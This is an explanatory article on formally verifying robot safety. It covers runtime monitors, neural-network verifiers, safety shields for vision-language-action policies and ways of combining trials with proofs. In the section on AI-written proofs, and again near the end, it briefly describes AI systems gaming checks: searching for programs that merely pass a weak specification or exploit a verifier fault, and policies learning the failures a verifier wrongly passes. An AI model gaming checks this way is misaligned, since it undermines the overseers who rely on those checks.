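Formal verification still requires human judgement about behaviour. A theorem prover can check that a robot never violates its specification, but someone has to imagine everything the specification allows and decide whether all of it is acceptable. If that person thinks only of good behaviour, the robot can pass verification and still behave badly in ways the specification allows.

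The 45% figure probably doesn't apply directly to professional engineers. The task was new to all the participants, mistakes had little consequence for them, and even the experts may rarely have checked specifications by hand. But Siu and colleagues note that their specifications, with 17 to 49 symbols each, were simpler than those most mobile robots need.

People trained in logic also have trouble with easier tasks. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), in which students and researchers who knew temporal logic judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants scored better than the capture-the-flag players, but they too generally found it harder to recognise a mismatch than a match.

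The belief that specifications are easy to understand persists despite this evidence. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) still lists interpretability among the benefits that formal methods could bring to learned robot policies.

Software can make specifications easier to check by generating examples of what they permit. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) presents formulas that describe dangerous traffic situations. The researchers used STL Debugger, a tool that generates a sequence of events satisfying a given formula. If the sequence looks wrong, the user revises the formula and tries again. The researchers had backgrounds in logic but still found the tool useful for refining their drafts. For the capture-the-flag formula above, such a tool might generate an example in which a player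 stands still with the flag, making the gap obvious. But a tool that shows only a few examples might miss that one.

### Checking the model while the robot runs

Engineers can't test a model against every situation in advance, but a robot can compare the model with what is happening around it now. A runtime monitor is a program that checks during operation whether the assumptions behind a safety claim still hold. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a way to derive one from the formal model used in the safety proof.

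Their example is a water tank that must never overflow. A controller adjusts the flow at least once every ε seconds. If the tank holds x litres and has room for m, the model lets the controller choose any inflow f up to

f ≤ (m − x)/ε

At that rate, the tank can't overfill before the controller's next decision. The model also predicts that after t seconds the tank will hold x + ft litres.

In each control cycle, ModelPlex checks whether the model could have produced the sensor measurements. In the researchers' logic, this check involves a program and a differential equation, which would be awkward to evaluate many times a second. A theorem prover therefore reduces the check to simple arithmetic beforehand and proves that any measurements passing the arithmetic test fit the model.

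Suppose a ten-litre tank contains 9.8 litres and the controller acts every half second. The largest inflow the model allows is 0.4 litres per second. If the controller's software requests 1 litre per second, the monitor rejects the request and carries out a fallback action proven safe, such as closing the valve. If the software requests 0.4, the tank should be full half a second later. If the tank still contains 9.8 litres, there may be a leak or a stuck valve, so the proof no longer applies and the monitor again triggers the fallback.

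A monitor that rejects unsafe choices protects against many errors in the control code. The controller can be unverified, as long as the monitor checks each decision before the machine acts on it. But the monitor is software too, and its compiler could introduce errors. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes VeriPhy, which produces verified machine-level programs from verified models. The same researchers built a verified program to recheck proofs from KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that ModelPlex uses, so that a bug in the prover is less likely to go unnoticed.

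A monitor can detect that the world no longer matches the model, but the warning may come too late to prevent an accident. On the freshly mopped hospital floor, the delivery robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, although its proof assumes 2. A monitor could detect this after a tenth of a second of braking, when the robot's speed has fallen to 1.0 metres per second instead of 0.9. By then the approaching nurse is about 0.9 metres away, but the robot needs a 2-metre gap to stop before they meet, and it is already braking, which is what the fallback would have it do.

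Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety only if the real machine deviates from the model by no more than a known limit, which engineers can build into the safety margin. If that margin already allows for a wet floor, the monitor would detect when the floor was even more slippery. Without a known limit, the monitor can still trigger the fallback as soon as possible, but nobody can prove that this will be early enough.

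The monitor also depends on the robot's sensors. It compares measurements only at certain moments and has to infer what happened in between. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors can't measure everything exactly. But if a sensor doesn't detect a glass door and the design doesn't allow for that, the measurements may fit the model until the robot hits the door.

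ModelPlex can't correct the specification. The passive safety theorem allows a robot to stop in front of a running nurse. If the robot does this on a floor that matches the model, the monitor won't report anything.

### When AI writes the proofs

In 1989, McCarthy identified two obstacles to program verification. Engineers needed better ways to write specifications, especially for programs that deal with the real world, and better systems for producing computer-checked proofs. AI is removing the second obstacle. It can now write computer-checked proofs of hard mathematical results, and language models already produce proofs about moving machines for KeYmaera X.

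An older objection to verification also matters less now. In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians trust proofs because other mathematicians examine them, but that hardly anyone would read the long, boring proofs that programs need. A sound proof checker checks every step of such proofs.

Making proofs easier to produce should help most with the code. Verdi's proof didn't cover its snapshot routine, and CompCert's didn't cover the part that misread comparisons. CompCert's main developer extended the proof partly because of the bugs that Yang and colleagues reported. If such extensions took little work, developers would have less reason to leave anything out of a proof. They could also verify more of the proof tools.

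Easier proofs would help less with the model. Engineers could use more realistic models, for example by proving that a robot is safe when its position, speed and braking are all uncertain at once, but they would still have to measure how well it brakes on a wet floor.

Easily produced proofs can also expose gaps in a specification. Fonseca and colleagues proved that IronFleet's specification would let a counter reach any value after a single request to add one. They also wrote a tool that makes random changes to a program and checks whether it still passes verification. If it passes with an important feature switched off, the specification probably doesn't require that feature, though a person still has to recognise that the feature matters. For one function, the tool needed about 8,000 attempts on average to find the change the researchers were looking for, so such searches become more practical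 as verification takes less work.

AI could also make weak specifications more dangerous. A human programmer who has to factor 14 knows not to answer 1 and 14, even if the specification allows it. An AI system that keeps trying programs until one passes verification may settle on a program that gives such an answer, or trigger a fault like NuBuild's that lets any program pass. If the AI also writes the specification, the people responsible for the robot may only read and approve it, which is the task that Siu and colleagues' participants did badly.

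## Can robots run by large neural networks be formally verified?

Engineers cannot yet prove that a large neural network will control a robot safely. They can prove some properties of small networks, including ones placed between a large network and the robot's motors. Such a proof can help keep a robot from driving into a wall, but it doesn't cover hazards that the small network's sensors don't detect.

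### From camera images to movement

Many recent robots run on neural networks called vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and produces movements. Developers usually start with a network trained on pictures and text, then train it further on recordings of people operating robots.

Many VLAs produce a short sequence of movements at a time, called an action chunk. In the experiments in *FailureSpot* (2026), a VLA called π0 predicted 50 movements, carried out the first five, then predicted again from new images. *Looking Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that policies of this type produce a chunk by starting with random numbers and adjusting them in small steps until they form a movement like those in the training data. The same scene can therefore lead to different movements on different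 attempts.

An engineer can read a robot vacuum's rule for stopping at stairs, but nobody can read such a rule from a VLA's policy, because it consists of hundreds of millions or billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. According to *LEAP* (2026), people discover that a VLA's action is invalid only when the robot tries it and fails.

### Why "do not hit a person" is hard to write down

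The proof about the hospital delivery robot used D, the distance to the nearest obstacle, but a VLA does not receive D as an input. A 256 by 256 pixel colour image gives it 196,608 numbers, and a person close by can produce an enormous variety of combinations of these numbers. The person might, for example, be in a wheelchair, under a blanket or half hidden by a door.

To specify "if a person is within a metre, do not move forward", an engineer would need a formula for which images show a person within a metre, and that formula would itself be a perfect person detector.

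Researchers therefore often prove only that small changes to one particular image don't change a network's answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind for networks that recognise indoor objects. The network has to give the same answer when the camera moves by a tiny amount, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is much less than a robot's camera moves in normal use.

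Another approach is to add a second network that generates images. In one of the competition's tests, a generator produces the view from a car, given the distance to the vehicle in front and four numbers that control the surroundings. Engineers connect it to the network they want to check, which estimates the distance from the image. The combined network's inputs are then the distance and the four numbers instead of pixels, so engineers can check whether the estimate is close to the true distance throughout a range. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover an overturned lorry if the generator never produces one.

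### Searching for a bad input

Neural-network verification starts with a region of possible inputs and a forbidden output. A program then searches the region for an input that produces that output. Any such input is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves that the network never produces the forbidden output for inputs in that region.

Here is a tiny invented network that sets a delivery robot's speed from the distance x, in metres, to the nearest obstacle. It has two neurons of a common type called a ReLU, which outputs zero instead of any negative number:

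h₁ = max(0, 2x)
h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)
speed = h₁ − h₂

The speed must never exceed 1.5 metres per second when the obstacle is within a metre. The input region is therefore every x from 0 to 1, and the forbidden output is any speed above 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bounds, works out each neuron's lowest and highest possible values. The highest possible speed is then the highest h₁ minus the lowest h₂. If the result is too high, the program splits the input region and tries again.

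| Distance x | h₁ | h₂ | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | Unknown, so split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | Unknown, so split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Proved |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Proved |

The three proved rows cover every distance from 0 to 1, so the network meets the requirement. Its real top speed is 1 metre per second. Interval bounds overestimate it because they combine the highest value of h₁ with the lowest value of h₂, which can't occur together when both depend on the same x.

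Better methods keep track of that dependence. Since h₂ is at least 2x − 1, the speed is at most 2x − (2x − 1) = 1. This proves the requirement for the whole region without splitting it. The leading tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds of this kind with splitting. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

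A proof about one decision doesn't cover a robot's whole journey. Li and colleagues explain how to combine a network with equations for the robot's motion and a barrier certificate, then check the certificate's conditions over a range of states. The competition includes nine control tasks of this general kind, but their networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and two to six numbers describe each system's state.

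### How large a network can the tools handle?

Each ReLU neuron either outputs zero or passes its input through, so verifying a network with 300 neurons can mean considering up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these two states. The networks in ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision, are this size. Bounds on the neurons' inputs usually, but not always, rule out most of the combinations.

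In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick. But *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) states that a tool that guarantees a definite answer can take exponentially long in the worst case. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete even for networks only four neurons wide. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a result that verifying networks in the rounded arithmetic computers use is PSPACE-complete for some kinds of requirement. Computer scientists generally expect PSPACE-complete problems to be harder than NP-complete ones.

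These results are about the worst case, and verification tools can handle some fairly large networks. The networks in the table come from 2026 tests, except for the last row, which is included for comparison.

| Network | Parameters | What the tools have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Requirements on turning advice, over ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
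| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives small changes to a photo |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |
| OpenVLA, a robot policy | About 7 billion | Not tested |

Most VLAs use transformers. The competition's small vision transformers have few layers because their designers simplified them to make verification feasible, and they label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. A separate study, *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), ran alpha-beta-CROWN on image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters.

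A network's parameter count alone is a poor guide to whether it can be verified, because a requirement about one pixel of one photo can be easy to check even for a huge network. Verifiers can also run out of time or memory. Konstantin Kaulen, who contributed a benchmark to the competition, gave alpha-beta-CROWN 60,000 requirements for six image classifiers trained to resist small changes to their input. It failed to settle about 5% of them within 1,000 seconds each. Vorobyov and Ilyushin eased the memory limit by splitting a network's parameters between two graphics processors.

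Marabou, another well-known tool, didn't enter the 2026 competition, but its developers contributed a benchmark with networks of 342,000 to 855,000 parameters. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) say that Marabou, alpha-beta-CROWN and all other existing verifiers work only on networks far smaller than a modern VLA.

People can design much larger networks to be easy to verify. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built image classifiers with 1 to 2 billion parameters in which a change to the image can never produce a larger change in the output. If the top label leads by a wide enough margin, no small change to the image can overturn it, and verifying this requires no search. But these classifiers avoid attention, a central part of most VLAs, because it is hard to limit in this way. The guarantee also covers only whether a label is stable, so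 a network could satisfy it while labelling a crouching child as a suitcase.

The verification tools can also make mistakes. In the main part of the competition, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 cases correctly and had one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT had 94 such results, and an early version of Agate had 955. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, even though its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning AI wrote much of its code.

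### FEARL: verifying a small part

Corsi and colleagues' system, FEARL, makes verification feasible by splitting the policy in two. A large controller takes the images and instruction and outputs between 12 and 128 numbers that describe the task. A small safety module takes these numbers and readings from safety sensors and chooses the action. The module has two layers of 32 neurons each.

The researchers verify only the safety module. Its rules must hold whatever numbers between −1 and 1 the controller outputs. So if the controller mistakes a wall for a doorway, it can't make the module break a rule in a situation where the rule truly holds.

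In the indoor version, the safety sensors measure distance along 11 beams across the half-circle in front of the robot. The robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward. One rule forbids driving forward if the middle three beams all measure 20 centimetres or less. Four other rules forbid driving forward or turning towards an obstacle on one side. In two other test settings, the safety sensors measure only the robot's position, or its position and heading, and the rules keep it away from the edge of its area.

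A verification program called ε-ProVe divides the module's possible inputs into regions and identifies those in which the module appears to obey every rule. While the robot runs, it carries out the module's actions unchecked in these regions. Elsewhere, a shield checks each action and replaces any that would break a rule. Checking only part of the time can save computation. It also limits how often the shield can interfere, which helps because a safe replacement may be a poor way to do the task.

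The researchers tested FEARL in three simulated settings: a flat playground with a moving disc, indoor navigation with a wheeled Stretch 2 robot, and outdoor navigation with a four-legged Unitree GO2. They tried the indoor robot with a custom controller and with one based on a small VLA called SmolVLA.

| Setting | Inputs certified | Violation rate without / with shield | Actions replaced | Success rate without / with shield |
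|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 0% / 0% | 0.09% | 100% / 100% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 1.3% / 0% | 0.12% | 73.1% / 71.3% |
| Indoor, VLA controller | 91.2% | 2.7% / 0% | 1.13% | 80.1% / 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 1.6% / 0% | 0.74% | 89.6% / 87.2% |

The shield eliminated violations in every setting. With it, the robot with the VLA controller succeeded 12 percentage points less often, even though the shield replaced only about one action in 90. Corsi and colleagues nevertheless describe the loss of performance as small. That robot also had a larger certified region than the one with the custom controller. How often a robot leaves the region and what it tries to do outside it matter more than the region's size.

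The researchers then ran a version of the indoor policy, without retraining, on a real Stretch 2 in an area of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. They certified 77.1% of the safety module's inputs. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided. Without the shield, it succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs. The shield intervened in 7.8% of steps. In one case, the tracking system gave the robot the wrong position, and the robot lost its way but still avoided obstacles.

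That is good evidence that the shield helped, but 18 runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of 15%, by the same calculation as for the robot vacuum's falls.

### What FEARL guarantees

FEARL's guarantee is probabilistic because ε-ProVe checks regions by sampling points rather than by computing bounds that cover every input. In the simulations, the researchers set it to give 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region breaks a rule. For the real robot, they used fewer points and the confidence fell to 97.6%.

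The 0.5% is a share of possible inputs, not of the robot's time. Corsi and colleagues prove that the rate of violations is at most

0.5% × certified share × d

where d measures how heavily the robot concentrates on its most frequent situations. If it visited all inputs equally often, d would be 1. If d were 20, the limit for the indoor robot with the custom controller would be 20 × 0.5% × 78.9%, or about 8% of steps. A real robot meets only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of readings, so d could be much larger and the limit could become useless. The simulated tests, with no violations, are more encouraging than this formula.

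Even a perfect proof of the rules would cover only hazards that the safety sensors detect. The real robot's laser scans at a single height, so it can miss a tabletop that sticks out above the beam. If a beam returns no valid reading, the software records 3 metres, the same value it records for open space, so a glass door could look like a gap.

FEARL's rules also don't account for people's speed or the robot's braking, both of which Mitsch and colleagues included in their delivery-robot proof. In the simulation, the indoor robot chooses an action every quarter of a second. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 37 centimetres in that time, so they could reach the robot before any of its 20-centimetre rules applied.

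The rules can also leave the robot with no permitted action. If the three leftmost and three rightmost beams all measure 20 centimetres or less, the rules forbid turning left, turning right and driving forward, and the robot has no action for standing still. Such an action would be easy to add, but someone has to notice that it is missing.

### Other ways to limit a large policy

A control barrier function is a formula for how far a robot is from danger. Engineers can use it to filter the robot's actions as it works. Suppose a robot arm's gripper is 10 centimetres outside the safety margin around a bottle. The filter might require each movement to leave at least 80% of that distance, so the gripper can approach by no more than 2 centimetres. If the VLA outputs a movement of 5 centimetres straight towards the bottle, the filter substitutes the most similar movement that meets the limit. At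 the next step the gripper may approach by at most 1.6 centimetres, and it never crosses the margin.

*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) applies this idea to whole action chunks and shows a real arm going around a bottle to finish its task. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a similar filter, AEGIS, that runs fast enough to correct a VLA's movements as it works.

This kind of filter can provide a proof only if its measurements are accurate, the robot moves as the model predicts, and a permitted movement always exists. Some versions include a "slack" term that lets the filter break the limit when no permitted movement exists, so these versions lose the strict guarantee. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that if the filter and the VLA use the same faulty camera, both can fail together. FEARL avoids that problem by using a separate range sensor.

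Learned safety filters are useful for dangers that nobody can write a formula for, such as a drink about to spill. Engineers train a network to predict from camera images whether the robot is approaching the point where it can no longer avoid failure, and the filter takes over before the robot gets there. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) develops filters that people can adjust with ordinary language. Learned filters give an estimate of safety, not a proof. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) note in *No Free Checker* that the reliability of learned checks depends on how well the network handles situations unlike its training data.

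The word "verification" doesn't always refer to formal proof. Wang, Wu and colleagues use a "verifier" to score several possible action chunks and pick the best. The verifier raised success rates by 6 to 18 percentage points, but it doesn't prove anything about the chunk it picks.

Conformal prediction gives a statistical bound. Suppose a robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Engineers compare its predictions with what happened in 99 trials kept out of its training, and sort the errors by size. If the 95th smallest error is 30 centimetres, the robot adds a 30-centimetre margin to its predictions. In a new trial like the others, the chance that the error exceeds the margin is at most 5%.

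This works for any predictor, including a huge neural network, because engineers only need to know its errors. But the 5% is an average, so the error might almost never exceed the margin in daylight and often exceed it at night. If the robot made ten predictions a second, each with a 5% chance of an error larger than the margin, such an error would occur about once every two seconds.

The bound may also concern false alarms rather than safety. *FailureSpot* uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot's behaviour looks abnormal enough to raise an alarm. It sets the threshold from successful runs on familiar tasks, which limits how often the alarm interrupts a run that is going well but not how many failures it misses. The limit can also stop holding when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by training its failure detector on deliberately altered scenes.

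### Hazards that depend on meaning

Partial guarantees could be enough for a robot that only carries sheets around a hospital in a locked compartment. It can hurt people mainly by hitting them, trapping them or blocking their way, all of which engineers can describe using positions, speeds and forces. The robot can keep its distance from a nurse without being able to recognise one. Factories already put fences around robot arms, which protect workers whatever the arms' software does. Similarly, the rules in FEARL's small module hold without anyone having to verify the controller.

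The argument is much weaker for a household robot that handles objects. Handing a toy to a baby can require almost the same movement as handing over a knife. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of simulated tasks built around this problem. In one pair, the robot has to put a power bank on a tray in one task and on a hob in the other. In another pair, it has to insert an object into a harmless slot in one task and into an electrical socket in the other.

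Pairing the tasks helps separate caution from clumsiness. A robot that drops the knife before reaching the baby hasn't necessarily refused to hand it over. Chen and colleagues therefore recorded whether each robot approached the object, whether it reached a point where harm was nearly unavoidable, and whether it finished the task.

They trained four VLAs on safe tasks only, then tested them on ten pairs. As the VLAs got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones when instructed to. Tests with π0 on a real robot arm showed the same problem.

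The researchers tried two remedies. First, they had a separate AI model check the scene and instruction and stop the robot if the task seemed dangerous, but that model also missed some dangers. Second, they trained the VLAs on examples of refusing, but the VLAs tended to learn superficial cues and mixed up safe and dangerous versions of a task that looked or sounded alike.

FEARL's safety module couldn't determine from the range sensor's 11 numbers whether the object is a toy or a knife. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limitation, giving the example of a glass cup that a robot shouldn't put near the edge of a table.

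Engineers can combine object recognition with formal proof. As *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) notes, Brunke and colleagues have used control barrier functions to enforce constraints that depend on what objects are. For example, if software labels a knife and a child, a filter based on these functions can keep them a metre apart. The proof covers the distance but not the labels, so if the software labels the knife as a spoon, the filter will allow the robot to hand it to the child.

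A manufacturer could avoid relying on those labels by forbidding the gripper from entering the knife drawer. This requirement depends only on the gripper's position, so engineers could prove it much as they prove that a robot stays away from a wall. But the robot would then be unable to put the knives away, and it could still pick up a knife left on the table.

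## How can observation and proof be combined?

Proof and observation tend to miss different things, so engineers can use each to check the other.

| | Casual observation | Designed trials | Operating records | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What people examine** | A real robot, briefly | A real or simulated robot | Many real robots at work | A mathematical model |
| **Situations covered** | Whatever happens to occur | Those the testers choose | Mostly common ones | All those in the model |
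| **What they must assume** | The robot's abilities go together as a person's do | Later use will resemble the trials | The software and conditions stay the same | The model and specification fit the world |
| **Cost** | Almost nothing | Staff, equipment and some breakages | Years of use, with the public exposed to any faults | Skilled work, though AI is reducing it |
| **Typical error** | Inferring broad competence from one success | Missing a fault nobody thought to test for | Overlooking rare hazards | Proving something that doesn't hold on the real floor |

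### Three methods and one table leg

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) uses three methods to study how BERT 2, a robot that is humanoid from the waist up, hands a table leg to a person. BERT 2 holds out the leg and checks whether the person is looking at it, pulling on it and touching it with a hand. It should let go only if all three are true. The researchers wanted at least 95% of handovers to succeed in a factory, or 60% in a research laboratory.

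They began with a model checker that calculates probabilities. In their model, the person always behaved correctly and each sensor was right 95% of the time, a figure they had guessed. The model checker calculated a success rate above 99.999%.

Next they ran the robot's real control code in a simulator. Only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, because the leg kept slipping out of the robot's hand. Nobody had considered this when building the formal model. But the simulator exaggerated the problem, since the real BERT 2 dropped the leg only three times in 100 attempts to pick it up and carry it.

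Finally, ten volunteers practised with the real robot and then took the leg from it ten times each. They succeeded 88 times out of 100. In the other 12 attempts, the robot dropped the leg twice, failed seven times to detect someone pulling and lost track of the leg three times. It therefore missed the factory target that the formal model had easily met.

The researchers used these results to correct both models. When they put the measured sensor errors into the formal model, its success rate stayed close to 100%, which exposed another mistake. The model let each sensor keep taking readings until all three were right, but they had measured errors per handover. With one reading per handover, the rate fell to 90.0%. Including dropped legs reduced it to 88.2%.

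The corrected simulator gave a success rate of 87.8% over 500 runs. In one run, the control code crashed because the program that plans the arm's movements didn't respond in time. A fault that rare would have had less than a one in five chance of appearing in 100 real handovers. When the researchers added this fault to the formal model, the model's success rate became 88.0%, the same as in the trials.

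Webster and colleagues see this agreement as a reason for greater confidence, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The formal result is just the product of four success rates, for gripping the leg, sensing the pull, locating the hand and planning the movement:

0.980 × 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The first three come from the same 100 handovers that the result is supposed to confirm. The researchers also adjusted the simulator, partly by trial and error, until its failures resembled the real ones. A better test would be to predict something new, such as the success rate with people who hadn't practised, and then measure it.

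The disagreements were more informative, and one exposed an error in a requirement. The robot was supposed to hand over the leg whenever the person was ready. It did so every time in the simulator's check but failed in 10 of 98 real handovers. In the check, "the person is ready" meant "the sensors report that the person is ready", so the check could never detect a sensor error.

All three methods also failed to test properly whether the robot would keep hold of the leg when the person wasn't ready. Every volunteer was ready every time, and so was the simulated person. The model checker gave a 100% probability that the robot would meet this requirement, but its model assumed that the sensors never wrongly reported that someone was ready. The researchers made this assumption because no such error had occurred in the trials, but none could have occurred when everyone was ready. Testing the assumption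 would require trials in which the robot offers the leg to someone who isn't ready, such as a person looking out of the window.

### Checking what owners teach a robot

Engineers can combine observation and proof before they deliver a robot, but its owner may then teach it something new. In *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*, Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021) asked 20 people aged 26 to 69 to set up Care-O-bot, the home assistant from the fridge example, for an imaginary older woman called Ethel. The participants taught the robot by using a screen to choose actions and the conditions that should trigger them.

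Some of the instructions they received conflicted. When the kettle was on, one behaviour sent the robot to the kitchen with its tray raised, and another made it ask whether Ethel was making tea and go to the sofa. The two had equal priority, so the robot might do either.

A program looked for such conflicts by comparing the conditions. Let P(b) be the set of conditions that must all be true before behaviour b can run. If

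P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂)

then b₁ can run whenever b₂ can. If b₁ also has a higher priority, b₂ will never run. If their priorities are equal, b₂ might not run. The comparison takes less than a second. Model checking could find more kinds of problem, but the researchers chose the simpler method because they would have had to explain a model checker's counterexamples to people with no training.

Each participant used the system with and without the checker, and tried the new behaviours on the real robot in both cases. Without the checker, they could see that the robot wasn't doing what they had taught it, but had to work out why. The checker showed them the two conflicting behaviours on the screen.

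Participants found the system about as easy to use with the checker as without it (average scores were 80 and 78 out of 100, respectively). When the checker was on, they rated the system more helpful for resolving inconsistencies (4.0 out of 5, against 3.3) and for understanding how behaviours interfere (4.45 against 3.8). Prior experience of programming robots made no significant difference, but only eight participants had any, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

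These scores measure people's opinions, not how many conflicts they fixed. The checker can also miss a clash between two behaviours whose conditions use different words, because it can't infer, for example, that someone near the sofa must be in the living room. Still, the study suggests a practical division of work, in which a quick formal check explains a problem that an owner might otherwise notice only as odd behaviour.

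### Cheap verdicts and credible ones

Ten volunteers can judge 100 handovers, but developers training a neural network may want verdicts on millions of attempts. Wan and colleagues compared about 150 ways of producing such verdicts, which they call verifiers, and sorted them by who or what does the judging:

- **People** are closest to knowing what the task requires, but they are slow and expensive.
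- **Rules and formal methods** apply a criterion that someone wrote down beforehand.
- **Trained neural networks** estimate success, often from video.
- **The robot's own policy or predictive model** supplies signals such as how uncertain it is about its next movement. These cost almost nothing, but a policy can be certain and wrong.

The survey's main finding is that verdicts become less credible as they require fewer resources and come earlier and more often. Wan and colleagues call this "no free checker". They base it on their reading of the literature and didn't measure credibility on a common scale.

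Formal methods seem to contradict the idea that more credible evidence takes more effort to get. The hospital delivery robot can repeat its distance test before every movement because the test takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second. A theorem covering every run of the robot's formal model supports the test. Running the test therefore takes far less effort than asking a nurse to watch, and the result is apparently more credible.

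The trend holds only if we count the work of making the proof's assumptions true. Someone has to measure the robot's braking on the ward's floors, and measure it again when the wheels wear down or the cleaners change the floor polish. If nobody does, a nurse's observation of the robot sliding may be more reliable than the proof. Wan and colleagues give the example of a safety filter whose theorem applied to an exact mathematical function, while the experiments used a neural network that approximated it. The filter's developers hadn't done the extra check that would have extended the theorem to the network.

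How far a verdict can be trusted also depends on how it is used. A verifier that wrongly passes one attempt in 100 may still be good enough for comparing two finished robots. But if developers train a policy to pass that verifier, the policy will tend to learn the kinds of failure that the verifier wrongly passes.

Wan and colleagues suggest rescoring the policy with verifiers that were not used to train it. If its score rises by 40 points on the training verifier but by 10 on the others, only a quarter of the improvement appears on the others. People could also serve as independent judges, since they would have to watch only a sample of attempts.

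### How a proof makes a record worth more

Under the 3/n rule, 1,000 missions without a failure show only that a robot probably fails in fewer than about 3 missions in 1,000. The rule uses no information about how engineers built the robot. If they have proved its safety software correct, there may be a good chance that the software contains no dangerous fault and so will never fail dangerously.

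Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a system "perfect" if it has no critical failures. A perfect emergency stop could still record the wrong time in its log. A proof can support a high probability of perfection, but not certainty, because the specification, the model, the code outside the proof or the proof tool may be wrong.

They show how useful this is when a simple system backs up a complex one. The British nuclear power station Sizewell B has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and the backup is hard-wired and much simpler. Suppose, for illustration, that the main system fails on one demand in 1,000 and that there is a 10% chance that the backup is imperfect. The chance that both fail on a particular demand is then at most

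1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

Engineers can't normally multiply two failure rates like this, because a situation that makes one system fail is often difficult for the other too. Multiplying works here because the backup either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the next demand is. Engineers then assume the worst case, that a faulty backup fails every time the main system does.

A delivery robot could have a similar design, with a neural network choosing its route and a small verified program stopping it when someone is too close. The calculation would apply only if the small program could make the robot safe without relying on the network. Someone would also have to estimate both numbers, and anyone too optimistic about one may be too optimistic about the other.

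Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, combine the probability that a system has no faults with its record of operating without failure. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that the delivery robot has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, it will fail in 1 mission in 1,000 on average. The robot then completes 1,000 missions without a failure.

A faultless robot was certain to do this. A faulty one would have done it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the robot has no fault is now

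0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.96

The record has raised the engineers' confidence from 90% to 96%. There is also at least a 96% chance that the robot will never fail dangerously because of such a fault, over any number of missions. No practical amount of testing could support that claim without the initial confidence.

The gain depends heavily on how often a faulty robot would fail. Only that rate changes in the table; the starting confidence stays at 90% and the number of clean missions at 1,000.

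| Failure rate if there is a fault | Confidence that there is no fault | Chance of a failure in the next 1,000 missions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.99% | Under 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96.1% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.9% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90.1% | 0.1% |

If the fault causes a failure only once in 100,000 missions, even a faulty robot would almost certainly have had a clean record, so the engineers have learned very little from it. A fault that rare is also less urgent for one hospital, though not for a manufacturer whose robots complete a million missions a week.

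Engineers rarely know how often an undiscovered fault would cause a failure. Strigini and Povyakalo note that engineers usually cannot establish even a minimum rate, because experiments cannot easily show that a very rare event is impossible. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, therefore uses whichever rate gives the most pessimistic answer to the question being asked.

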